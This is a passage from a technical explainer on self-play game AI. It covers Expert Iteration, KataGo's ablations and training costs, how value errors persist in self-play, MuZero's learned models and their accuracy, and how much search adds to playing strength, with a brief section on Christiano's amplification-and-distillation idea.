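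Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop, which they called Expert Iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The tree search is a slow expert that finds good moves in individual positions. The network is a fast apprentice that learns to imitate the expert and generalises its choices to other positions. The network then guides the next searches, which makes them stronger.

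In this account, two quantities determine how fast the system learns. The gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much a round can gain, and the quality of the imitation determines how much of that gain the new apprentice keeps. The system therefore gains little from a strong search if the network is too small to copy it, and nothing from a search that only repeats the network's prior, even if the network imitates it perfectly.

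Anthony and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They first compared two training targets taken from an ordinary tree search with 10,000 simulations: the single move that the search chose, and the full distribution of visits, as in AlphaZero. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visits was about 50 Elo stronger. The visit target only lightly penalises confusing two nearly equal moves, so training can concentrate on the decisions that matter.

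The apprentice then made the expert much stronger. A search guided by the trained policy won 97% of its games against the same search without it, whereas doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its score only to 56%. Later apprentices playing without search beat the searching experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, when each side used 10,000 simulations.

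The differences from AlphaGo Zero show which parts of the loop are optional. Anthony and colleagues played no test matches between versions and found no need for them. They took one position from each game so that a single result would not appear in the data many times. They added no noise at the root because their selection formula tries every root move at least once. Their value network learned to predict the results of games between apprentices, which take little computation to play, while AlphaGo Zero's value network learned from games between experts. AlphaGo Zero could generate this better data because it used about 100,000 times as much computation.

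### Faults in the loop and KataGo's repairs

KataGo reduced the computation needed for self-play training by addressing specific weaknesses. To measure what each change contributed, Wu repeated roughly the first two days of training with one component removed at a time, then rated the networks after equal amounts of self-play computation. The complete system was rated 1,329.

| Component removed | Elo | Elo lost | Extra training needed to reach that Elo |
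|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomisation | 1,242 | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 1,276 | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1,168 | 161 | 1.55 times |

The last column gives the factor by which each component speeds up training. For example, the run without playout cap randomisation needed 1.37 times as much computation as the complete system to reach 1,242.

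**Playout cap randomisation.** Value training gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. Policy training gets a target at every move, but the network learns little from that target unless the search is long enough to depart from the prior. As a result, Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, the network learns move quality quickly, but learns who is winning slowly and with a lot of noise.

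KataGo therefore searches most moves briefly. At first it gave a random quarter of turns a full search of 600 simulations and the rest a fast search of 100 simulations without exploration noise. After two days it raised these numbers to 1,000 and 200. Only the full searches enter the training data. At the initial settings, the average turn uses $0.25 \times 600 + 0.75 \times 100 = 225$ simulations, so the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as searching every turn in full, and still yields two thirds as many policy targets.

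Wu compared this random mixture with fixed budgets of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 simulations, and it beat all of them. In an informal test, the run with 600 simulations produced so few game results that its network overfitted badly, fitting those games but generalising poorly, until Wu doubled the number of recent positions it trained on.

**Forced playouts and target pruning.** Forced playouts stop the search from abandoning a move after one bad evaluation. They guarantee any root move that has received a visit at least

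$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

visits, where $N$ is the number of simulations so far and $P(a)$ includes the noise. If noise lifts C's prior to 0.24, a search of 600 simulations gives it at least 17.

Most moves that noise promotes are bad, however, and AlphaZero's policy target includes their visits, so the network learns to predict the exploration along with the good moves. After each full search, KataGo subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ visits from every move except the most-visited one. It keeps any visits that PUCT would have made anyway given the final values, and it drops moves left with a single visit. This removes visits spent exploring moves that turned out to be bad, while good moves found through exploration keep theirs. The amount of exploration can then be set to suit the search without also having to suit the policy target.

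**Global pooling** is a repair to the network. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each layer computes new numbers for a point on the board from that point and its near neighbours. Information needs many layers to cross a Go board, although distant stones often matter. In a ko, for example, the players take turns capturing a single stone, and a player usually has to make a threat elsewhere before recapturing. The right local move therefore depends on the threats available across the whole board.

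At a few places in the network, KataGo takes the averages and maxima of some of its internal values over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. This pooling helped little early on and much more later, when the networks were deeper. Distance alone doesn't explain that pattern, because the first network, with six blocks of two layers, could carry information at most 14 points without pooling, less than the width of the board. Wu suggests that the overall state of the game matters too, since strong players simplify when ahead and complicate when behind.

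KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and what the final score will be, as well as who will win. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, AlphaZero's training target shows only that the position was worse than predicted. KataGo's ownership error also shows where the misjudgment was, so the network needs fewer games to correct it. The benefit lasted to the end of the test runs, when the networks played at roughly the strength of a human professional. Wu recommends predicting the components of any target that can be broken down this way. KataGo also uses its score prediction to choose moves, which changes the objective of the search as well as the training.

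KataGo's network also learns more from each position by predicting the opponent's next search policy. This target has only 15% of the weight of the main policy target, and KataGo never uses the prediction to play.

The Go-specific inputs give the network information it would otherwise have to learn, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones and whether a ladder works. A ladder is a chase that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn it early. AlphaGo Zero, whose input was only the stones, learned ladders much later in training than other basic ideas.

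### What training costs, and the current networks

KataGo's published 19-day run used about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo had used about fifty times as much, running 2,000 GPUs of the same model for about two weeks (74 GPU-years). KataGo was at least as strong, winning 239 of 400 games against ELF with 1,600 simulations per move on each side, a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo.

The six factors in the table multiply to 9.1, which leaves much of the fiftyfold gain unexplained. Multiplying them also assumes that the components help independently, but Wu removed only one at a time. Wu thinks 9.1 is probably too low, because several techniques were still gaining in value when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remainder to engineering. Starting with a small network must also have helped. By Wu's rough formula, an evaluation by the first network took about a twenty-fourth as much compute as one by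 the last, and with search the first network reached strong amateur level after 18 hours.

Volunteers are still generating games to train KataGo. According to KataGo's *About This Run*, this public run began in November 2020 from where an earlier official run stopped. By mid-November 2026, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million training games, about 25 times as many as in the published run.

KataGo's network design has also changed. Its July 2026 release was the first to support transformers, in which every point on the board can use information directly from every other point. The project added its first transformers to the public training run on 25 August and soon switched self-play to them. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. On 15 September it reported that training was fast and healthy, but that flaws in the training were probably still making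 the transformers weaker than they could be. In mid-November the newest network, a transformer, was also the strongest with a reliable rating. The ablation results above all come from the older convolutional networks, so the benefit of global pooling in particular may not apply to transformers.

### Amplification and distillation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw this loop as a possible way to train AI systems safely. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes the search as a form of amplification that calls a weak policy many times and combines the answers into a better decision. Training then distils that decision into the policy, which learns to reach it without the computationally heavy search. The improved policy makes the next amplification stronger, so the network's training target keeps changing.

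AlphaGo Zero's search does not play games out to the end but relies on the network's value estimates. The game results used in training come from finished self-play games. Christiano writes that AlphaGo Zero amplifies its network by search plus a rollout to see who wins, which is inaccurate if he means a rollout within the search.

Such a system appealed to Christiano because it needs no complete reward function for everything people care about. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises a reward, and a reward that captures human intentions is hard to write down. AlphaGo Zero instead applies an operation that improves its policy and converges towards a fixed point, a policy that the operation no longer changes. If people could find an operation that made a policy more capable while keeping it aligned, they could start from a weak, aligned policy and repeat the operation until the policy was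 powerful.

This all depends on that condition, and Christiano did not think tree search would meet it in general. He thought that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter on the post explains that the search maximises whatever function it is given, and that strongly optimising an imperfect function leads away from what people wanted. Christiano was more hopeful about letting a policy that already "wants" to be aligned think for longer.

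Another comment objects that distillation also needs a guarantee. Supervised learning produces a network that matches the amplified policy on the training data, but this doesn't guarantee what the network does elsewhere. The commenter considers this the hardest part of the scheme. Go offers a partial remedy that most tasks lack. The rules determine who wins each game, so training regularly checks the value estimate against a result from outside the loop. A system that broke questions into parts and trained on its own combined answers would have no such check unless its builders added one.

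Reaching a fixed point doesn't mean the policy plays well either. In the three-move example, if the network gives B all the probability and there is no noise, PUCT puts every visit on B. The training target then equals the prior, so the policy doesn't change, even though B is worth 0.30 and C is worth 0.60.

### How an error survives from one round to the next

Self-play corrects overrated moves much more readily than underrated ones. When the network overrates a move, the search plays it, the games go badly, and training lowers the estimate. The search avoids moves the network underrates, so there are no game results to correct the low estimate.

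Playing a move in self-play does not always correct the network's misjudgment of it. The value output is trained to predict who wins between two copies of the same program, and both copies make the same mistakes. Suppose a group of stones can live, but only through a sequence that neither copy finds. The group dies in game after game, so the network learns to predict that it will die. That prediction is accurate for the training games but wrong about the position, and more games of the same kind would make the network more certain of it.

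Tests against earlier versions can miss such errors for the same reason. AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule compares overall strength, so a new network can pass while keeping every error its predecessor had. The public KataGo ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and the project warns that this may inflate them slightly.

In 2.5% of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move drawn from its policy, searches the new position and trains on it, so that the network learns how to answer moves it would seldom play. For these positions, the search's estimate replaces the game result as the training target, so an error in the network's value estimates can pass through the search and become part of the target.

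Random errors, by contrast, such as a lucky win or an odd evaluation, disappear among millions of other examples, and the next batch of games replaces them. The errors that survive recur in the same direction and also shape the data, either by steering games away from the evidence against them or by making both players mishandle that evidence.

KataGo's developers have found errors that ordinary training did not correct. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a famous Go problem that modern programs uniformly failed. Starting from a network about as strong as ELF, Wu trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors with self-play that explored this one problem. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network trained for a few months only on 9×9 positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had significantly misjudged. According to the page, this network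 will no longer evaluate other board sizes accurately. In both cases, people had to notice the errors and change which positions the network trained on.

The public run has uploaded 958 networks, so a researcher could track an error over time. The test would use positions whose correct move is known by proof or exhaustive analysis, and record that move's prior, value and visit share in successive networks with the same search budget. If the prior stays near zero while the value after the move is correct, that suggests a lack of exploration. If the value after the move stays wrong even though training games often reach that position, both sides are probably misplaying it in the same way, and correcting the error would require a stronger outside opponent or a hand-made set of continuations.

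## MuZero: searching without being given the rules

In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules that AlphaZero's search relies on with a learned model. The search is given the list of legal moves in the current position, but no other rules. The program matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also learned to play Atari games from screen images.

### Three learned functions

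MuZero's network consists of three functions, which gradient descent trains together:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns recent observations $o$ into a hidden state $s^0$, which is an array of numbers. In Go, the observations are the last 8 board positions. In chess they are the last 100, so that the network can predict draws correctly. In Atari they are the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them, which $h$ condenses into about 9,200 numbers.

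The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action $a^k$ and produces a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but its input is a hidden state instead of a board. The superscript counts steps inside the model, so $s^2$ represents the situation after two hypothetical actions.

### One simulation, step by step

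Before a search, the program runs $h$ once on the real observations to get $s^0$, then runs $f$ on $s^0$ to get the root priors. It removes illegal moves from these priors.

A simulation then selects moves by the PUCT formula. Suppose it picks an action $a^1$ that earlier simulations have tried. The tree already holds the hidden state $s^1$ and the reward $r^1$, so the search looks them up and applies the formula again. This time it picks an untried action $a^2$. The program runs $g$ on $s^1$ and $a^2$ to get $r^2$ and $s^2$, runs $f$ on $s^2$ to get a policy and a value, and stores the results as a new node, which represents the game state only by the array $s^2$, without a board or screen.

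The search finally passes the result back up the path. For the first action it is

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \gamma^2 v^2$$

where the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less. In Atari $\gamma$ is 0.997. If the model predicts 10 points for the first action, none for the second and a value of 200 after that, $G$ is about 208.8. Board games have no discount and no rewards before the end, so the search passes back only the value, as in AlphaZero.

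Atari scores can reach hundreds of thousands, which would make PUCT's exploration bonus negligible. MuZero therefore rescales the average values so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the averages in a tree run from 150 to 250, two actions worth 200 and 250 end up 0.5 apart. But if a single mistaken prediction gives one imagined continuation an average of 1,000, the same two actions are only 0.06 apart, and the prior has far more influence on the choice between them.

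### Training on five hypothetical steps

For each training example, the program takes a moment $t$ from a stored game, computes $s^0$ from the observations up to then, and applies $g$ five times, using the actions that the player really took. It compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\, l^r(r_t^k, u_{t+k}) + l^v(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) + l^p(\mathbf{p}_t^k, \pi_{t+k}) \,\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

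The three losses compare the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$, the predicted value with a target $z$, and the predicted policy with the search policy $\pi$ at that point in the game. Corrections for an error at the fifth step pass back through all five applications of $g$ and into $h$. For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward loss and use the final result as $z$.

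Atari games can last 108,000 frames, so the value target there looks only ten steps ahead and fills in the rest with an estimate:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

Here $\nu_{t+10}$ is the value that the search computed ten steps later. Using a later estimate in the target is called bootstrapping. Since $\gamma^{10}$ is about 0.97, if a player collects 30 points in ten steps and has an estimated 1,000 still to come, the target is roughly 1,000, of which 970 is the program's own forecast. Real rewards reach the value function because later targets contain them, but they arrive through a chain of estimates. In board games, the value target comes directly from outside the training loop.

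MuZero's hidden state only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy. No term in the loss compares it with the real board or screen. Two different positions could therefore share a hidden state if their predictions were the same, and the model could follow rules unlike the game's.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) shows the extent of this freedom by computing hidden states for the same recorded play in two ways. One method ran $h$ on each real observation, while the other ran $h$ only on the first observation and then applied $g$ repeatedly. The two series of hidden states occupied completely different regions of the state space, even though they described the same moments.

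### Illegal moves and finished games inside the tree

| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next position | Rules | Dynamics function |
| Legal moves at the root | Rules | Rules |
| Legal moves deeper in the tree | Rules | No check; the priors have to rule out illegal moves |
| End of the game | Search stops and uses the real result | Search continues and uses predicted values |

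Illegal moves never occur in the training games, so the policy quickly learns to give them almost no probability. Training treats the end of a game as a state that no further action can change, so the network should keep predicting the same value however far the search goes past the end.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined such trees in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained small MuZero networks on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board) and three Atari games, together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. One Gomoku tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point and several continuations beyond a win. In one continuation, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still correctly favoured Black. Over 500 games, values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. Nodes past the end of the game became more common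 in late positions and in larger searches.

The one difference from ordinary MuZero is that training the decoder also pushes these networks' hidden states to keep enough information to reconstruct the board. Playing strength changed little, but the hidden states of an ordinary MuZero may be harder to read.

### A learned world for the search to optimise in

In AlphaZero, gradient descent produces the policy that guides the search and the value that the search maximises. In MuZero, it also produces the model of the game that the search uses and, in Atari, the rewards that the search adds up. The search algorithm is still hand-written, but nothing below the root of the search tree comes from the real game. Even when a line of play ends in checkmate, the search uses a predicted value instead of the true result, however long it runs.

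The learned dynamics function $g$ is another place where a misaligned objective could enter. A move can score well because $g$ predicts the wrong consequences, even if the value function evaluates real positions correctly. To tell a prediction error from an evaluation error, a tester can play the same moves in the real game, apply $h$ and $f$ to the resulting position, and compare that value with the one the search obtained through $g$. If only the search's value is wrong, the fault is in $g$. If both are wrong, the network evaluates the position itself incorrectly.

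Guei and colleagues found that this gap generally grew with each step through $g$ and was larger for positions from early training games, which the finished network would seldom reach. MuZero trains on five steps, but at 400 simulations the search trees for Go and Gomoku were about 15 moves deep on average.

In Go, the predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average of 15 was much more accurate than a single one. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the errors were consistently in the same direction.

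### Value equivalence

A model can misrepresent the world and still be good enough to plan with. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. They start from the Bellman update, which recalculates a position's value as the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the position that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

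The average is over the actions $a$ that a policy $\pi$ would choose and the positions $s'$ they lead to. For a given set of policies and value functions, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same updates for every policy and function in the set. Adding policies and functions to the set rules out more models, until only a perfect model of the environment remains.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement so that a model qualifies if each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the real environment. The model can ignore anything that doesn't affect those values, such as the background of an image, and can even have the wrong rules. In a simple grid world, one qualifying model allowed many diagonal moves that the real environment forbids, but its errors balanced out and every policy had the correct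 value.

If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same position), then the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. If the model is wrong about even one of these policies, this is no longer guaranteed. In the earlier three-move example, A is worth 0.10 and C is worth 0.60. A model in which C loses still gives the correct value of 0.10 for a policy that always plays A, because that policy never plays C. A search in that model would keep choosing A.

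MuZero is much closer to this one-policy case than to the full guarantee. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues proved that reducing MuZero's loss also reduces the model's error for the single policy that generated the training data. But planning is meant to find a better policy than the current one, and the proof doesn't cover such policies. As a partial remedy, they stored earlier versions of the policy and trained the model to predict the values of those versions too. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score.

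### How accurate the learned model is

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 for 1 million steps on a version of Lunar Lander with no random events, and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent at several stages to test its model on earlier and later versions of its own policy.

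Their measure of error takes a real state and a sequence of $h$ actions:

$$\left|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k} \,\right|$$

The first sum is the discounted reward the actions actually earn, and the second is the reward the model predicts. For a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences the policy would produce. They looked ahead at most 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, as far as the models had looked ahead in training.

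Even for the policy that produced its training data, MuZero's model had errors that were close to zero one or two steps ahead but grew steadily with distance. By this measure, the model isn't fully value equivalent for its own policy.

He and colleagues then checked every sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole (256 per state) and every sequence of 4 in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This held in all three games and seemed to become clearer as training went on. A plausible reason is that a well-trained agent varies its behaviour less. An agent that has learned to balance the pole seldom drops it, so its recent data contain few examples of what a bad push leads to.

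The comparison between stages of training matters more, because a model might be wrong about bad actions and still be useful. Models were most accurate when evaluating the policy from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. In Breakout the effect was weak at 5 steps ahead, but it was stronger in all three games at 50 steps. If a model gives a better policy too low a value, searching deeper in that model will not find that policy.

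### What the errors mean for planning

To see how much planning the learned model could support, He and colleagues ran the search with that model and with the true one, each with the usual priors and with equal priors for all actions. In every case they replaced the value function with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone.

| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
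|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | Some success, far below the true model | Failed completely | Failed completely |
| Learned priors | Better than the policy alone | Better than the policy alone | No better than the policy alone |

Even where search with the learned priors helped, it helped much less than search with the true model. He et al. conclude that MuZero's policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction errors were smaller on sequences explored with the learned priors than on those explored with equal priors.

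Grill and colleagues found that PUCT penalizes the search for departing from the prior. In MuZero, this penalty therefore also limits how far the search strays into parts of the model that have had little training. Since the penalty weakens with more simulations, a longer search relies more on predictions for unfamiliar actions. Guei and colleagues found that very large searches made play worse in two of the Atari games they tested.

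The planning test was harsher than MuZero's normal operation. Random play consists largely of action sequences that a trained agent would avoid, and in Lunar Lander it ran for up to 128 steps, although the model had trained on only 10. When MuZero's search used its value function, it improved on the policy in all three games. He et al. tested no board games, and their measure wouldn't work there because MuZero's board-game training leaves out reward prediction. In Go, MuZero performed about as well as AlphaZero with its perfect model, even in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training. The failure of unguided search is therefore strong evidence of model error in simple control tasks and Atari, but only a reason to check for it in Go.

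Further training corrects the model's errors unevenly, as it does the errors in AlphaZero's values. The agent tries actions that the model overrates, and the results correct the model, but it rarely tries actions that the model underrates, so those errors can persist.

### How later versions deal with model error

The most common change to MuZero is to supervise the hidden state. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which adds a consistency loss that trains the state predicted by $g$ after each hypothetical step to be closer to the state that $h$ computes from the real next observation. In tests that removed EfficientZero's additions one at a time, removing this loss hurt performance most, and the program did poorly in most of the games without it.

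That result comes from training with little data, and the benefit doesn't carry over everywhere. In *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of such algorithms, the consistency loss slowed early learning in noughts and crosses, where successive boards differ by only one mark. Guei and colleagues found that the same loss made decoded Breakout screens much clearer but had almost no effect on decoded Go boards. Changing the consistency and decoder losses produced no clear trend in playing strength in either game, so a hidden state that is easier to decode is not necessarily better for planning.

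Recent systems have mostly kept some form of this supervision. *UniZero* (2024) uses a transformer with a memory of earlier states to predict the next state. ScaleZero, described in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), trains a single network on many tasks with the next hidden state among its targets. With a shared network, training on one task can interfere with learning another. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero's successor and keeps the consistency loss, but warns that model error may still make the search's value estimates less accurate early in training or when the data come from an outdated policy.

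Another approach is to estimate how unreliable the model is. Ordinary MCTS gives a well-supported prediction the same weight as a poorly supported one when it averages them. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) passes an estimate of uncertainty up the tree along with the value, and uses it to steer the agent towards actions it has little data on, which also gathers the data the model lacks. The program solved versions of Deep Sea, an exploration puzzle that standard AlphaZero and MuZero practically can't solve.

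Random events cause a different kind of error. The original dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts one next state for each action. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that MuZero's loss can favour a wrong model when the model draws its next state at random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth +1 or a state worth −1. Half the time, a correct random model draws the state that did not occur, so its average squared error is 2. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 is wrong, because the true average is 0, but its average squared error is only 1.25.

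Voelcker and colleagues correct this by sampling several predictions from the model and subtracting their variance from the loss. In the example, the correct model's error falls to 1 and the wrong model's stays at 1.25. This fixes the training of the model but not of the value function, because MuZero's loss compares the value of a state sampled from the model with the outcome of a different state that occurred. They recommend training the value function separately with a standard value-learning loss. Deterministic models avoid the problem and can still predict average values correctly one step ahead, though stochastic models performed better in some environments.

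## How strong the network is without search

Switching off the search in a trained program shows how well the network plays alone. The difference between the network's rating and the full program's rating is what search adds during play. It doesn't include what search contributed during training, when search results served as the network's training targets.

### Running the comparison

Braun tested a chess program by freezing its weights and changing only the number of simulations. The program had trained for 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics processors. The search used no noise and played its most-visited move. Braun counted simulations instead of seconds, so a faster computer would finish sooner without searching more. Two programs with no randomness would repeat the same game, so Braun started from 50 different openings and played each one from both sides.

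The opponents were copies of Stockfish 13 that could examine only a fixed number of positions per move. Each limit has a known rating $R$. A program that scores a share $s$ of the points against such an opponent gets the rating

$$R + 400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The raw network scored 44% against an opponent rated 1,700, which puts it 42 points lower, at 1,658. Such estimates are more reliable when the opponent is close in strength, because one extra win in a 100-game match moves the rating by 7 points if the score was 50%, but by 122 points if it was 98%. Braun therefore ran matches against two opponents at each budget and used the result nearer to 50%.

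Some opponents should also be unrelated to the program. When Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, they included the earlier AlphaGo matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on related programs come out unrealistically high. A likely reason is that two versions with the same network misevaluate the same positions. The version that searches deeper finds most of what the other finds and more, so it beats that version more often than it would beat an equally strong unrelated program.

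"Without search" also needs a definition. KataGo can average its policy over up to eight rotated and mirrored copies of the board, which takes one evaluation per copy but looks no further ahead. Another player might ignore the policy, try each legal move and pick the one whose resulting position has the best value. This looks one move ahead and takes about 30 evaluations in chess. It usually plays better than the policy alone, so results for the two methods should be labelled separately.

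### AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points

The AlphaGo Zero tournament gave every program five seconds per move, except that the raw network needed only one evaluation.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, searched with 176 graphics processors. Two years later, a better network using a single evaluation per move was rated 89 Elo points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

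Search added 2,130 Elo points to that network. Under the Elo formula, this corresponds to odds of $10^{2130/400}$, or about 211,000 to 1, but nobody has observed such odds. They are calculated from smaller differences. The steps in the table from the raw network to the full program are 89, 595, 1,119 and 327 points, which correspond to odds of about 1.7, 31, 630 and 6.6 to 1. Multiplying the unrounded odds gives about 211,000 to 1. This assumes that strength against one opponent carries over exactly to the next and that the formula still holds when one side almost never wins.

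A direct match could hardly check the odds of 211,000 to 1, because showing them with 95% confidence would take more than 600,000 games without a loss. Winning 100 games out of 100 would show, with the same confidence, only that a program wins at least 97% of the time, which is a lead of about 600 rating points. The rating gap is good evidence that the raw network would lose almost every game, but it is not good evidence of exactly how rarely the network would win.

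The scale's link to human ratings also rests on few games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) anchored AlphaGo's ratings to Fan Hui's professional rating, then 2,908. AlphaGo played ten games against him, five formal and five at a faster pace, and won eight. On this scale, AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays at the level of a professional far below the world's best.

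### Chess and Go at increasing budgets

Braun's chess program shows how the gain builds up as the same network gets more simulations.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred simulations bring half of the total gain of 1,593 points, and the last 90,000 bring 9%, so any estimate of what search adds to this program needs to state the number of simulations.

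Each rating is based on 100 games, which gives it a margin of error of about 50 points either way, and the opponents' own ratings add more uncertainty. At 100 simulations, the results against the two Stockfish opponents imply ratings of 2,328 and 2,456. The first hundred simulations therefore add between 611 and 798 points, depending on which opponents are used to calculate the ratings. The deeper searches ran more simulations in parallel, four at a time at 10,000 simulations and sixteen at 100,000. Parallel simulations are less efficient, so the last two gains may slightly understate the effect of extra depth alone.

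A chain of match results links KataGo's raw network to human players. It starts with ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 simulations per move and won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

1. Suppose that ELF OpenGo would beat the world's best player about ten times out of eleven. In 2022 that player's rating was 3,845, so ELF gets at least 4,245.
2. Its final version was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395. KataGo's published 2019 network was about equal to that version, so it gets the same rating at 80,000 simulations.
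3. Reducing KataGo from 80,000 simulations to 1,600 costs about 834 points, which leaves 3,561.
4. A 2022 KataGo network playing without search won 27 of 3,200 games against that opponent. This puts it another 823 points lower, at about 2,738.

That is the level of a weak professional. With 8 simulations per move, the same network reaches about 3,063, which would place it among the world's top 500 players. It overtakes the best human somewhere before 128 simulations, and at 512 it reaches about 4,500, more than 600 points above any human.

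The estimates depend most on the assumption in the first step. ELF won all twenty games, which shows, at the usual confidence level, only that it wins at least 83% of such games. A true win rate of 83% would lower every estimate by more than 100 points, while one above ten in eleven would raise them. The 834-point difference comes from games between KataGo networks, and such games tend to exaggerate differences in strength. If the real difference is smaller, the raw network's rating is above 2,738.

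Results on KGS, a Go server, agree with the estimate. Three accounts that ran a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked between 31st and 35th, among humans who ranked from 6th to 78th in Europe. People play less seriously online than in tournaments, which raises the program's rank, but they can also play the unchanging program repeatedly until they find a weakness, which lowers it.

### MuZero in Go and in Atari games

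MuZero searches with a learned model, but in Go it kept pace with AlphaZero even when the searches were far longer than those used in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the number of simulations at successive stages of training, and in Go longer searches made MuZero much stronger at every stage.

In Atari games, by contrast, using more simulations per move raised MuZero's average score slightly, up to about 100 simulations. Beyond that, the score levelled off and then fell a little. The network had trained with 50 simulations per move. Even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy, MuZero played well. The average covers all 57 games, with each score rescaled so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%.

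Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the policy has learned much of what search would find. The planning ablations in the previous section support the first explanation for at least one game, Breakout. The second can only be part of the explanation, because in Ms. Pac-Man the network scored better with search than without it throughout training. Some games also leave no room for improvement, since MuZero already gets the maximum score with 50 simulations in Pong (21 points) and Boxing (100 points).

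An Atari score can't be converted into Elo, because Elo measures results against opponents and an Atari score does not. An average over 57 games can also hide a large gain in one of them. The comparison between Go and Atari therefore supports a claim about where the curve flattens, but not about how many times more valuable search is in Go than in Atari.

### Chess networks built to play alone

AlphaZero's network learns to guide a search, and its ability to play well alone is a by-product. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play with no search at all. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances. They trained transformers, the largest with 270 million parameters, to predict these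 estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest.

The network does not look ahead, but all its training data came from a search. The experiment measures how much of Stockfish's judgement a fixed calculation can reproduce, not how much AlphaZero loses without its search. Ruoss and colleagues also help answer the second question, because they entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, in the same tournament. Each pair of programs played 400 games.

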